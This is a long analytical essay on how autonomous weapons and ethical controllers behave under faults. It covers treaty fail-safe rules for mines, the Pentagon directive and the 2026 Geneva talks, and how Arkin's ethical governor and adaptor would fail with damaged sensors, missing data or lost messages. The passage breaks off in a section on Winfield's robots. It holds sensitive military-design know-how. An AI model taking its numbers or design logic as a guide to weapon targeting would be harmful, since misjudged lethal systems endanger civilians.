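International law has required some weapons to make themselves harmless for more than a century. Hague Convention VIII of 1907, in the text published by the US State Department, covers torpedoes and naval mines that explode on contact. Article I forbids navies to use them unless they meet these conditions:

| Weapon | When it must become harmless |
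|---|---|
| Unanchored contact mine | At most one hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it |
| Anchored contact mine | As soon as it breaks loose from its mooring |
| Torpedo | When it has missed its mark |

A weapon can meet all of these conditions without a radio. The one-hour limit starts when a person loses control, like a modern lost-link rule, and a simple timer can enforce it. The rule for anchored mines suits a fail-safe design in which cable tension keeps the mine armed. But most autonomous weapons would need a far shorter time limit, because a weapon that attacks 12 times a minute could make 720 attacks in an hour.

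The convention is much weaker on anchored mines. Article III only requires countries at war to "do their utmost" to make them harmless within a limited time. If a country stops watching its mines, it must announce the danger zones, but only as soon as military needs permit. Countries without suitable mines were allowed to convert their existing ones "as soon as possible", with no deadline.

Article VII contains the largest gap. The convention applies only if every country fighting in the war is a party to it, so if one is not, none of the others are bound. *1907 Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* concludes that the convention has therefore never strictly applied in any war. The convention also excludes modern influence mines, which detect a ship without touching it. The paper nevertheless finds that the convention has influenced customary law,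 the rules that bind states because of their general practice.

### Failure limits for mines on land

The CCW's *Amended Protocol II* (1996) adds numerical limits for anti-personnel mines delivered remotely, for example by artillery or aircraft. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

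Suppose an aircraft drops 1,000 of these mines and all of them activate. Up to 100 may remain after 30 days, and no more than one may still work after 120. If exactly 100 fail to self-destruct, the backup has to disable at least 99 of them:

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

The protocol applies the final limit to the two mechanisms combined, which matters if they share a weakness. Suppose the backup fails in 10 of the 1,000 mines. If its failures are unrelated to those of the self-destruct mechanism, about one mine will have both failures and still work. But if damp causes both, all ten failed backups could be among the 100 mines that did not self-destruct, leaving ten working mines, which is ten times the limit.

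A self-destruct mechanism has to set off an explosion, and at least 900 of these explosions in 30 days would endanger anyone crossing the area. The protocol defines self-deactivation as the irreversible exhaustion of a part the mine needs, such as a battery. Self-deactivation is close to fail-safe, because a battery that dies early also disables the mine. However, the mine still contains explosive, and nobody can tell from a distance whether it still works.

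The limit of 1 in 1,000 is a standard for design and construction, so one minefield is weak evidence of whether a type of mine meets it. If every mine has exactly that chance of still working, a field of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one working mine and a 26% chance of containing two or more. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need to leave about 3,000 mines for 120 days and find none still working to be 95% confident that the type meets the limit.

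Anti-personnel mines laid by hand must meet the same limits unless they are inside a marked and fenced area that soldiers monitor. The protocol sets no numerical limits for other remotely delivered mines, such as those meant for vehicles. It requires only that, "to the extent feasible", they self-destruct or self-neutralize (become inoperable without blowing up) and have a backup.

None of this applies to the depot robot, because the protocol defines a mine as a munition placed on, under or near the ground that a person or vehicle sets off. In a 2012 statement reprinted beside Heyns's report, campaigners argued that mines and armed robots are closely related because both respond to a signal with force. The mine limits could be a model for a drone standard. For example, a treaty could specify how many drones out of 1,000 may still be armed ten minutes after losing their links. But a drone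 can travel a long way in ten minutes, so the treaty would probably need to limit distance too.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Department of Defense excludes mines from its directive on autonomous weapons. The directive requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapons it covers will work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapons must also be robust enough to minimize the probability and consequences of failures. A reliable safe state helps reduce the consequences but doesn't make failures less likely.

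The directive's policy section sets no failure limit like the protocol's 1 in 1,000. Elsewhere, the directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The lack of a single limit allows different standards for a ship's gun and a robot on a road, but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a weapon complies.

If a weapon can't complete an engagement within its intended limits and its link is down, it can't get instructions from an operator, so its only option under the directive is to break off. The policy section has no separate rule for lost links, so a drone that loses its link may continue if it is still within its limits. Meeting the requirement also depends on accurate measurements. A drone whose navigation is off by 5 kilometres can leave the permitted area without detecting it.

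Operators must also receive clear feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for deactivating its functions. A robot that compensated for a broken leg without reporting it would not meet the feedback requirement. One of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. A drone without a receiver would have to do this itself, and could do so only if it detected the behaviour.

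Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The exemptions include some supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against objects such as missiles. An American depot robot would not qualify for that exemption, because it targets people.

These requirements may have changed in 2026. A presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year. In October, Hindustan Times mentioned the order but described the directive in its existing terms and did not report a new version.

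### The Geneva text and conference of 2026

The UN expert group on autonomous weapons adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after three years of work. The report is not binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The group's chair summarised it for delegates the following week, in a speech automatically transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He described measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand its use and expected effects in different circumstances. A weapon with a silent fault would not meet that requirement, but its operators would have no reason to suspect this.

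The adopted text is weaker on failure than earlier drafts. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text no longer refers to reliability, predictability, explainability or traceability, or to design and development. The organisation blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening it. The design references matter because nobody can add a fail-safe mechanism to a drone that has already lost its link. Some of the chair's measures may still apply to design, since he said they cover several stages of a weapon's life.

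The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS included a line on timely deactivation and on self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization. Amended Protocol II defines the last three for mines. Neither the chair's summary nor Human Rights Watch mentions whether the line survived, and Hindustan Times reported in October that the adopted text was still unpublished. The draft is therefore evidence that states considered such a measure, but not that they agreed to it.

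States also disagree about what they accepted. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the references to human control and judgment create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control. On that reading, a weapon could continue its mission after losing its link without breaking any new rule. Austria wanted the text to become the basis for treaty negotiations, although it complained that a few delegations had made fundamental last-minute changes.

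The convention's review conference ran from 16 November until early on 21 November. It agreed a two-year mandate that lets the expert group recommend a binding protocol but does not order treaty negotiations, although 70 of the convention's 128 parties had supported negotiations by September. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

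Press accounts of the decision mention no new rule on malfunctions. The ICRC regretted the outcome and urged states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, Anews reports. Whether a ban on unpredictable weapons would cover damaged ones depends on when states judge predictability. Heyns notes that parties to the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances, but they do this internally and need not disclose the results. A depot robot could pass such a review with an undamaged camera, then become unpredictable a year later when a stone hits the lens. Reviewers would have to test the robot with damaged parts to learn how it behaves in that condition.

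### Who answers for a malfunction

Suppose a stone twists the depot robot's camera between two inspections, and the robot shoots a road worker. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that it may be unfair to blame anyone for some deaths that autonomous weapons cause. His argument is mainly about machines that learn and make their own choices. Their programmers can't predict everything they will do and may have warned the army about this, a commander doesn't control the machine's choice, and the machine itself can't be punished in any meaningful sense. Sparrow thinks a just war requires that somebody can fairly be held responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

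The usual reply is that the people who build and use the weapon remain responsible. The Pentagon's directive requires this of its own personnel. Some of the Pentagon's opponents agree. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed a line in the draft Geneva text that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Commanders already accept the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and they could accept a similar risk when they activate a robot. Sparrow thinks this comparison becomes less fair to the commander as the weapon's choices depend less on the commander's orders.

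The reply works best when somebody neglected a known problem. Tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for missiles, and the maker of the Lohatla gun had not told South Africa about a similar broken pin abroad. In such cases investigators can ask who knew and what they should have done. The twisted camera is a harder case, because an army can make the commander answerable for the robot without showing that the commander did anything wrong.

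Amended Protocol II makes each party to a conflict responsible for all the mines it uses, but requires criminal penalties only for people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of its rules. A faulty mine can therefore leave a government with duties even when there is nobody to prosecute.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed something similar for autonomous weapons in *War Torts* (2016). A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. Crootof argues that an autonomous weapon could seriously violate the law of war without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, so there might be no one to convict of a war crime. She would make the state liable instead. The road worker's family could then receive compensation without proving that any soldier or programmer acted intentionally or recklessly, and the cost would give governments a reason to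 buy better fail-safe mechanisms.

This would not be enough if Sparrow is right that a particular person must be answerable for each death. It also might not cover every malfunction, because a government could argue that a broken camera caused an accident, not a violation. A treaty could close that gap by making states pay for any civilian harm from an autonomous weapon's malfunction, whether or not it broke the law of war, but states that expect to use many of these weapons would have a clear reason to refuse. The family would also need evidence of the fault. The army would probably hold both the camera and the log, and the log might record the road worker as a raider.

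## The ethical governor when sensors or weapons are faulty

If the depot robot logs a road worker as a raider, the false label can mislead investigators after the shooting. It can also cause errors in software that checks the shot against the law of war before the robot fires. Probably the best-known such software is the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin designed with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan at the Georgia Institute of Technology and published in 2009. They named it after the device that kept early steam engines within safe limits. The rest of the robot's software finds targets and proposes attacks, and the governor checks each proposed attack and suppresses those that break coded rules.

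The US Army Research Office funded the work with a three-year, $300,000 grant, according to Communications of the ACM, which said it was unclear whether the Pentagon would ever use the system. The project began with a survey of soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the public. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) reports that 59% of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The typical respondent was a man in his 20s or 30s with a positive attitude to robots, so wider opinion may differ. The governor gives a robot a narrow version of this right. The robot can refuse only on grounds that people have coded, and it depends on sensors and databases for the facts.

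### How the governor decides

In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe the governor as a component added between the robot's control software and its motors and weapons. It evaluates a possible attack only while people have authorised lethal force, a military need exists and somebody has accepted responsibility.

The governor first collects evidence by turning data from the sensors, the motors, the mission plan and outside intelligence into a list of simple statements, such as "target is within the kill zone" or "target is near a medical facility". It rebuilds this list each time the control software proposes an action.

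The governor then checks the identification. The recognition software must supply a class, such as "combatant", and a certainty that reaches a threshold people set before the mission.

Next come the prohibitions, which programmers derive from the law of war and the rules of engagement (a military's own instructions on when to use force). Each is a logical formula. The one that protects cultural property is

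target identified AND target near a cultural landmark

If this is true, the governor blocks the attack, because the prohibitions are satisfied only when all of them are false.

The attack also needs at least one true obligation, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". Arkin explains in the UNODA volume that this order comes from a human commander. A drone will therefore not attack a lawful target that no order covers.

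Finally, the governor estimates the damage. Starting with the most effective weapon, it searches for the release position that would do the least harm, and rejects any position that would break a prohibition. It compares the expected harm with a limit that depends on the target's military importance:

| Importance of target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
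| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

If the harm is over the limit, the search moves to a less effective weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, the governor blocks the attack. The whole procedure comes down to this:

```
if certainty has reached the threshold
   and every prohibition is false
   and at least one obligation is true
   and some weapon and position keep damage within the limit:
       permit the attack
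otherwise:
       block the attack
```

A component called the lethality permitter sits in front of the weapons and carries out the governor's decision. When the governor blocks an attack, it also reports to the planning software and the operator which rule the attack would have broken.

The first published listing of this short algorithm went directly from the damage search to "engage target", with no branch for a failed search, although according to the surrounding text a failed search had to block the attack. A governor coded exactly as listed would have attacked even after finding no acceptable attack. Arkin and his colleagues added the missing branch in the later paper.

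### What the simulations tested

The designers tested the governor on a simulated drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. They set the drone's control software to attack every enemy it identified, so that only the governor could restrain it.

In one simulation, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it had permission to attack. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition applied and the governor blocked the attack. Arkin and colleagues based the scenario loosely on a real event.

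In the other scenario, the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. The drone had orders to engage convoys. The governor rejected bomb release positions that would have damaged either building and found one that spared both, though the bomb might have killed the people in the taxi.

A Hellfire missile might also have spared the taxi. In the designers' invented weapon data, a bomb endangers civilians within 2,000 feet and a Hellfire only within 20 feet, but the bomb has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy, compared with 20% for the Hellfire. The search stops at the first weapon whose harm is within the limit, so it never compared the two.

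These simulations are fair evidence that the governor can restrain bad control software. A controller that attacks every enemy it sees, wherever they are, behaves much like one with a serious programming fault, and the governor corrected its behavior. But the drone had identified the soldiers and the convoy correctly, the cemetery and the hospital were on its map, and the simulated weapons worked. Neither simulation included a broken sensor, a false label or a lost message, so we have to work out from the design how the governor would respond to those faults.

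### Missing and mistaken targets

Total loss of target data is the easiest fault for the governor to handle. If the depot robot's camera goes black, no target identification is certain enough to reach the threshold, so the governor blocks every attack. This leaves the soldiers asleep in the depot unprotected, but it also prevents the robot from shooting a road worker.

This works only if the governor can detect that data is missing. If the image freezes, the governor will keep rebuilding its evidence from the same old picture. It has a branch for enemies who surrender, which blocks the attack and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner, but a man who put down his rifle after the image froze would never trigger it.

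A confident false identification is much worse. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and the recognition software labels a figure on the road "raider" with a certainty of 0.97. When the lens was sound, 3 in 100 clearances at this score were wrong. Now the lens is damaged and 30 in 100 are wrong, but the score is still 0.97 and passes the threshold, because recognition software can give high scores even when the images are bad.

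Raising the threshold to 0.96 would change nothing. Raising it to 0.98 would stop these clearances, but it would also stop the robot from firing at the 70 real raiders, and a different scratch might produce scores of 0.99.

The later checks use the same label, so they are unlikely to catch the error. If the governor has an obligation to engage raiders, the false label makes that obligation apply. The damage estimate is also too low, because it counts the road worker as an enemy rather than a civilian. One error at the start can therefore let the attack pass three of the four tests. A prohibition might still stop it, but only by chance, for example if the road worker is standing next to a hospital.

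Outside intelligence could help more because it does not come through the damaged lens. The governor is meant to combine it with the robot's own data, though its designers had not settled on a method. Suppose a patrol reports road workers near the gate, and such a report is 20 times as likely if the figure is a worker as if he is a raider. Taken at face value, a certainty of 0.97 that he is a raider means odds of 97 to 3, or about 32 to 1. Dividing by 20 gives 1.6 to 1, a certainty of 0.62, and the governor would block the attack.

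Arkin and colleagues also suggest that a robot unsure of its target should try to become more certain before it fires, perhaps by moving closer. That is sensible, but the risk of error depends on how the robot combines several looks. If each look through a scratched lens has a 5% chance of wrongly passing the threshold for firing, and one pass is enough, then ten independent looks have about a 40% chance of approving an innocent person as a target.

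### When a missing fact counts as permission

A position error can disable a prohibition even when the governor is working correctly. For example, a rule might forbid attacks within 200 metres of a cemetery when soldiers are 150 metres away from it. If an error in the drone's navigation makes them appear 80 metres farther away, the software calculates a distance of 230 metres. It then evaluates "Target near a cultural landmark" as false, and the attack may proceed.

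The damage search can make position errors more dangerous. In the designers' data, a bomb damages buildings within 500 feet, or about 150 metres. The search therefore treats a release position that puts the bomb 155 metres from a hospital as no worse for the hospital than one that puts it 400 metres away. If the nearer position is better for a taxi on the other side, the search will choose it, and an error of 5 metres will be enough to damage the hospital. Programmers could add a safety margin for the usual navigation error, but it would not allow for an undetected fault such as a camera twisted by two degrees, which misplaces a target 1,000 metres away by 35 metres.

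The protected building may also be missing from the data, perhaps because the map is old or the connection to it has failed. The governor's list of evidence then contains no statement about a landmark, and the effect depends on how the software treats a missing statement.

The published descriptions explain that the governor matches its evidence to the formulas and evaluates them, but not what value a formula gets when the evidence is missing. The prototype's reasoning software was written in Lisp, a programming language in which a search that finds nothing usually returns the same symbol that means "false". Its programmers could therefore easily have treated missing evidence as false, but the use of Lisp does not establish that they did.

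If they did, the effect of a lost sensor or database would depend on the wording of each rule:

| Rule | Effect if the evidence is missing |
|---|---|
| Forbidden if the target is near a cultural landmark | The prohibition disappears |
| Forbidden if the target is NOT in the kill zone | The governor blocks the attack |
| Obligatory if the target is an enemy convoy | The obligation disappears, which also blocks the attack |

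The first two rules are both prohibitions, but when a fault keeps the robot from establishing the relevant facts, the first allows an attack and the second forbids it. The second is safe because the robot has to establish something before it may attack. Programmers could rewrite the first in the same way, to forbid an attack unless the robot has confirmed that no landmark is near.

Designers could also give the software a third value, "unknown", and have the governor block an attack unless every prohibition was definitely false. If a target was identified and might be near a landmark, the prohibition would be unknown and the governor would block the attack. However, a drone without a map would be unable to attack anything. The third value also would not help if a map looked complete but omitted a clinic, because the software would have no reason to record "unknown" instead of "false".

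A brief loss of data could be enough to lift a prohibition, because the governor evaluates its rules afresh each time the control software proposes an attack. If a loose cable hides the cemetery in a random 1% of checks, and the software proposes the same attack ten times a second, there is a 63% chance that the prohibition will fail to apply at least once in ten seconds. In the simulations, a blocked drone went back to its mission, which would limit the number of attempts. A safer rule would keep a block in force until the robot had consistent evidence that the landmark was not there.

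The governor can also lose access to its rules. It stores prohibitions from the law of war in one database, which can be changed only with a special two-key permission, and obligations from the orders for a particular mission in another. If a memory fault makes the first database return an empty list, the test "every prohibition is false" succeeds because there are no prohibitions to check. The mission database still contains an obligation to attack, so the governor permits the attack. If the mission database fails instead, no obligation is true and the robot holds fire.

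An engineer could guard against this by making the governor count its prohibitions and block every attack if the number is wrong. The published descriptions include no such check. The two-key permission protects the rules against tampering, which is a different problem.

### When the decision is right and the shot is wrong

A robot with a misaligned gun can kill the wrong person even when every part of its governor works. Suppose a raider stands 100 metres from the depot robot. The robot identifies him correctly, no prohibition applies and its orders require it to fire, so the governor permits the shot. But a knock has bent the gun's mount by two degrees, and the bullets pass 3.5 metres to one side of the raider and hit a road worker.

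The governor checks the action the software has commanded, which may not be the action the gun performs. It receives data from the motors, so programmers could write a rule that blocks an attack when the turret stops short of the commanded angle. This rule would not detect a bent mount, because the turret would still turn to the commanded angle. The damage estimate would also be wrong, because it covers the area around the intended point of impact.

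The last fault is a lost message. When a prohibition applies, the governor sends a suppression message to the lethality permitter, which then replaces the attack with something harmless. When the attack passes every test, the governor notifies the permitter that the attack is permissible. The published descriptions do not specify what the permitter does if it receives neither message.

If the permitter allows an attack unless it receives a suppression message, a broken wire or a crashed program lets a forbidden attack proceed. If one message in 1,000 is lost, a fleet whose governors sent 5,000 suppression messages would carry out about five forbidden attacks. If the permitter instead blocks every attack until it receives permission, the same faults make the robot hold fire. This design is fail-safe, like the spring-loaded gun lock described earlier.

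Each permission should also apply to only one attack and expire quickly. Otherwise the permitter might use permission granted at 10:00 to attack a raider to release a shot at a road worker at 10:01.

### The ethical adaptor

Arkin and Ulam designed a second component to respond to harm that the governor fails to prevent. *An ethical adaptor* (2009) describes software that uses simulated guilt to change a robot's behaviour. Arkin and colleagues stress that this "guilt" is only a number and that the robot feels nothing.

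After each attack the robot assesses the damage, using its own sensors and reports from soldiers on the ground. Guilt rises if

observed damage − predicted damage > threshold

This is the same kind of residual a fault monitor uses, but here the measurement is the number of dead and injured people or the damage to buildings. Criticism from operators can also raise the level.

The amount of guilt comes from a formula that the designers adapted from a psychological model. Leaving out an adjustment for the operator and a starting threshold, both of which are absent from their worked example, it is

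guilt = *a* × (sum of each harm × its weight)

The factor *a* falls as the mission becomes more important: 1 for low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. The weights in the demonstration were:

| Harm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite |
| Civilian casualties | 1 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target justified | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target justified | 25 |

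In the demonstration, a simulated drone helicopter bombed an enemy unit and predicted no harm to civilians. Soldiers on the ground then found that the bomb had killed two, and the drone's sensors showed a badly damaged building. The adaptor rated each kind of excess harm at one level, so the guilt was

0.75 × (0 × ∞ + 2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

This exceeded the limit for bombs, so the adaptor disabled them for the rest of the mission. The drone attacked its next target with missiles and again killed more civilians than it had predicted. Guilt reached the maximum of 100, and the adaptor disabled every weapon. The drone could still have scouted, but it could not have fired again until a review after the mission, unless an operator overrode the adaptor and accepted responsibility. The designers chose all these numbers arbitrarily.

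In the arithmetic that most computers use, the first term, 0 × ∞, gives "not a number", and any test of whether that result is greater than 100 is false. A program that followed the formula literally would therefore never disable a weapon. The prototype must have handled this case separately, since it got 57.75.

The governor cannot detect that the gun is bent, but the adaptor might. The death of a road worker when the software predicted no civilian harm is strong evidence that something has gone wrong, but it means somebody has to die first. If the robot's bullets hit only an empty bank 3.5 metres from the raider, the damage is no greater than predicted and guilt does not rise. A simpler monitor that measured how far each shot landed from its aim point could disarm the robot at that stage.

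One death may not be enough to disable all weapons, either. If every attack did the same harm as the bomb in the demonstration, the adaptor would disable them after two attacks on a mission of low or medium importance, with four civilians dead. On a mission of high importance, each attack would add only 38.5, so the adaptor would disable them only after three attacks and six deaths. A commander may have reason to accept more risk for an important target, but a bent gun is no more accurate on an important mission.

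The adaptor also disables the most destructive weapons first, regardless of which one caused the harm. This makes sense if the robot has misjudged the effect of a large bomb. But if the depot robot carries a grenade launcher as well as its bent machine gun, and the machine gun kills a road worker, the adaptor might disable the launcher and leave the robot with only the inaccurate machine gun.

False identification is worse because it can hide the harm. If the scratched lens makes the robot label the dead road worker as a raider, its damage assessment will count one dead enemy. Predicted and observed civilian deaths are then both zero, so guilt stays at zero and the robot keeps firing. Soldiers could correct the count, as they did in the demonstration, but only if they reach the body, recognise the mistake and have a working link to the robot.

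In Arkin and colleagues' design, each robot also keeps its own level of guilt. If a hundred robots shared a faulty recogniser, each might have to harm civilians before its adaptor disarmed it. A commander who received the first report could disarm them all if the communication links worked.

Arkin and colleagues seem right to argue that a robot that can give up its weapons after unexpected harm is better than one that can't. Guilt can only rise during a mission, so the adaptor never gives a robot back a weapon unless an operator overrides it. The adaptor could add to the harm only by disarming a robot that people were relying on, or by leading a robot to use a faulty weapon instead of a working one.

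### Arkin's case for robots that hold fire

The governor's design assumes accurate identification of targets, with a reliable measure of uncertainty. Arkin and colleagues describe this as "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations", but they expect it to become possible eventually. The summary of Arkin's first report on the project, which Schneier (2008) reprints in part in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, describes the work as "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

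Arkin argues for continuing because soldiers often behave badly. His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians by unnecessarily hitting or kicking them or damaging their property. Sixty percent of marines and 45% of soldiers did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians.

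He gives several reasons why robots might do better. They need not feel anger or fear, or ignore facts that contradict their expectations, as the crew of the Vincennes may have done. They could carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that penetrates walls, and combine information from many sources faster than a person could. Robots working alongside soldiers might also record and report crimes. He also repeats that a robot can wait when it is unsure of a target.

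The survey shows that troops could behave much better, but not that robots would do better than troops. It recorded what troops admitted to and believed, and most of the mistreatment it covered was far less serious than killing. It gives no rate of wrongful attacks to compare with a robot's.

Of these reasons, the willingness to hold fire holds up best when the robot is damaged, because it covers every fault that lowers the robot's certainty. It does not protect against faults that leave certainty high, such as the scratched lens with its score of 0.97.

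Arkin lists five "daunting problems" that researchers still had to solve, including distinguishing combatants from civilians and assigning responsibility, but damage to the robot is not among them. In the 2017 UNODA volume, he still described ethical autonomy as in the early stages of basic research and thought battlefield use was likely a decade or two away. Armies have adopted autonomy itself more quickly. The drone that hit Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 apparently chose its own target, and nothing like a governor appears in the public accounts of it.

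### The critics

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist and roboticist, disputes the assumption about identification in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012). He argued that robots lack the sensing to tell combatants from civilians, and that better sensors would not be enough. Programmers would also need a definition of a civilian that a computer can apply, but the law defines civilians mainly as people who are not combatants. Soldiers can use common sense and their understanding of the situation to decide who is a civilian, but robots have neither. He also pointed out that nobody has a measure for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage, so the governor's table of permitted damage is not based on an agreed scale.

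Arkin accepts that much of this is true of present systems, so the two disagree mainly about what future systems will achieve. Recognising tanks or launchers in open country is far easier than recognising a fighter without a uniform, and a governor limited to the first task might avoid most of Sharkey's objection. But damage strengthens Sharkey's argument, because even an excellent recogniser can't be certified for use with damaged cameras on the basis of tests with undamaged ones.

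Fleischman, in *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*, goes further and calls the governor's goal impossible. He starts from the logician A. N. Prior's claim that a formal system for moral reasoning would need a complete description of the relevant rules and of every relevant aspect of the situation, and argues that combat changes too quickly for anyone to supply that description. He concludes that computer scientists should condemn such projects, which he compares to the 1980s American plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, from which the software engineer David Parnas resigned.

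This argument would also count against human soldiers, who don't have a complete description of the battlefield either, and Arkin only claims that robots could do better than they do. A governor that knew about nine hospitals out of ten would still protect those nine. The philosophers on whom Fleischman relies also thought it might be possible to formalise important parts of ethical reasoning in a specific context. But a weaker form of his objection is sound. If the software treats anything it has no evidence for as false, each gap in its description of the situation removes protection from the people it leaves out. The governor would not protect the tenth hospital, and would report that an attack on it had broken no rule.

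A third objection is about language. In *This "Ethical Trap" Is for Roboticists, Not Robots* (2017), Keith Miller, Marty Wolf and Frances Grodzinsky examined publicity about a simulated robot that tried to stop simulated people from falling into a hole. They argued that a decision is ethical only if it is part of a process by which the decision-maker develops ethical expertise, and that describing this robot as making ethical decisions was misleading.

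Their example was not a weapon, but by the same standard the governor doesn't make ethical decisions either, because it applies fixed rules and learns nothing from applying them. The adaptor comes slightly closer, because it changes what the robot may do after the robot causes harm, but it can only switch weapons off. Its designers also planned to let a review after the mission add new prohibitions, but had not built this.

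Even if the software prevents unlawful attacks, its name may matter to the people who decide whether a damaged robot stays in service. Arkin's final report to the Army calls the software an artificial "conscience", in quotation marks. A commander who took that word seriously might expect the robot to hesitate before shooting a road worker, and might leave it at the gate with a scratched lens until the next scheduled inspection.

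## Other ethical controllers and safety filters under faults

The ethical governor can only block an attack that other software proposes. Some other controllers simulate the results of each possible action and choose which to take. Others come with a mathematical proof of how they choose, or continuously adjust a robot's movements to keep it out of danger. Researchers have tested these designs on small robots and in simulations, but none of the tests described here involved a weapon, so the effect of a fault in an armed robot has to be inferred from the designs.

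### Simulating the consequences of each action

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, added a "consequence engine" to a small wheeled robot called A. Every half-second the engine simulates about 30 possible moves, looking ten seconds ahead, and predicts what each would mean for the robot and for anyone nearby. It then rates the danger to each of them. In their example, a person is walking towards a hole in the ground:

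| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

A score of 10 means falling into the hole, and 4 means a low-speed collision. If every move leaves the person equally safe, the robot chooses a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the move least dangerous for the person. Here it goes right and bumps into the person before they reach the hole.

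In the experiments, a second robot, H, stood in for the person, and the hole was virtual. H could not detect the hole but turned away from obstacles, so A could save it by getting in its way. A avoided the hole in every run when it was alone, and it intercepted H every time H was heading for the hole.

The third experiment added another endangered robot, H2, at the same distance from the hole. A saved at least one of them in 19 of 33 runs (about 58%), including 3 (9%) in which it saved both. It saved neither in the other 14. Winfield and colleagues describe one run in which the engine favoured neither robot, and A tried to reach both until it was too late. In his blog post *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, Winfield (2014) described a failed run as "really great dithering".

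A dithered because the two dangers were equally urgent, not because a part had broken. It succeeded mainly when small differences in starting position or time made one danger appear first. The researchers could have added a rule for choosing between H and H2, but they thought the choice of rule should be based on ethics, not engineering. A rule that made A stick with its first choice, even a random one, would probably have saved more robots. It would also help with intermittent faults, because a loose cable that hid first one danger and then the other could cause the same dithering.

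### What a fault does to the predictions

A relied on a laboratory tracking system to locate the robots and on a laptop to run the simulations and send commands over WiFi. The researchers had programmed the surroundings into the simulation beforehand, so A could not respond to changes in them. If someone had moved a real hole by half a metre, A would have steered around the hole's old position and might have driven into the hole.

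Running a new simulation every half-second corrects some errors. For example, the engine assumes that H moves in a straight line, and when H drifts off that line, the next simulation starts from H's new position. But a constant error remains, because each simulation starts from the same wrong map.

Damage to the robot can also make the predictions wrong. In ten seconds, A could travel at most 1 metre and H about 0.7 metres. Suppose H is 0.5 metres from the hole and A is 0.6 metres from the point where it could intercept H. A needs 6 seconds and H reaches the hole in about 7, so the engine sends A to intercept H. If a worn motor has halved A's speed, A needs 12 seconds, but the engine will keep predicting success for about 2.3 seconds, until its updated positions show that A will be late. By then A may have lost the chance to save someone closer. A self-model that updates after damage, like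 the one in the four-legged robot that inferred it had a shorter leg, could prevent this if the sensors that update it still work.

The consequence engine might also stop working altogether. In the general design, it runs alongside an ordinary controller that can operate without it. For the first experiment, the researchers chose a goal that would have led the robot into the hole under the ordinary controller alone, so a robot that kept moving after its consequence engine crashed would have fallen in. It would be safer to let the controller move the robot only while fresh predictions keep arriving.

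In an article on the robotics site Robohub, Winfield compares the engine to a governor that inhibits bad actions but does not choose good ones. When it inhibits every action except one, however, the robot has to take the one that is left. For robot A that action is bumping into someone, and for the depot robot it could be shooting. Suppose the depot robot's camera labels a road worker as a raider, and its simulation predicts that he will kill the soldiers asleep in the depot unless the robot fires. Every other action then scores 10 for danger to the soldiers, so only the shot remains. When a label is false, a rule against letting people come to harm can therefore cause an attack that no other software had proposed. Without such a rule, though, the robot would have no reason to stop a real raider.

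### A helpful robot with one line changed

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, built a similar controller for a humanoid robot 60 centimetres tall. A second humanoid stood in for a person who had to choose between two buttons, one right and one wrong. The helper knew which was right and could do nothing, walk to either button or point at either one. For each action, it predicted where both of them would end up and gave each a score:

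*q* = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

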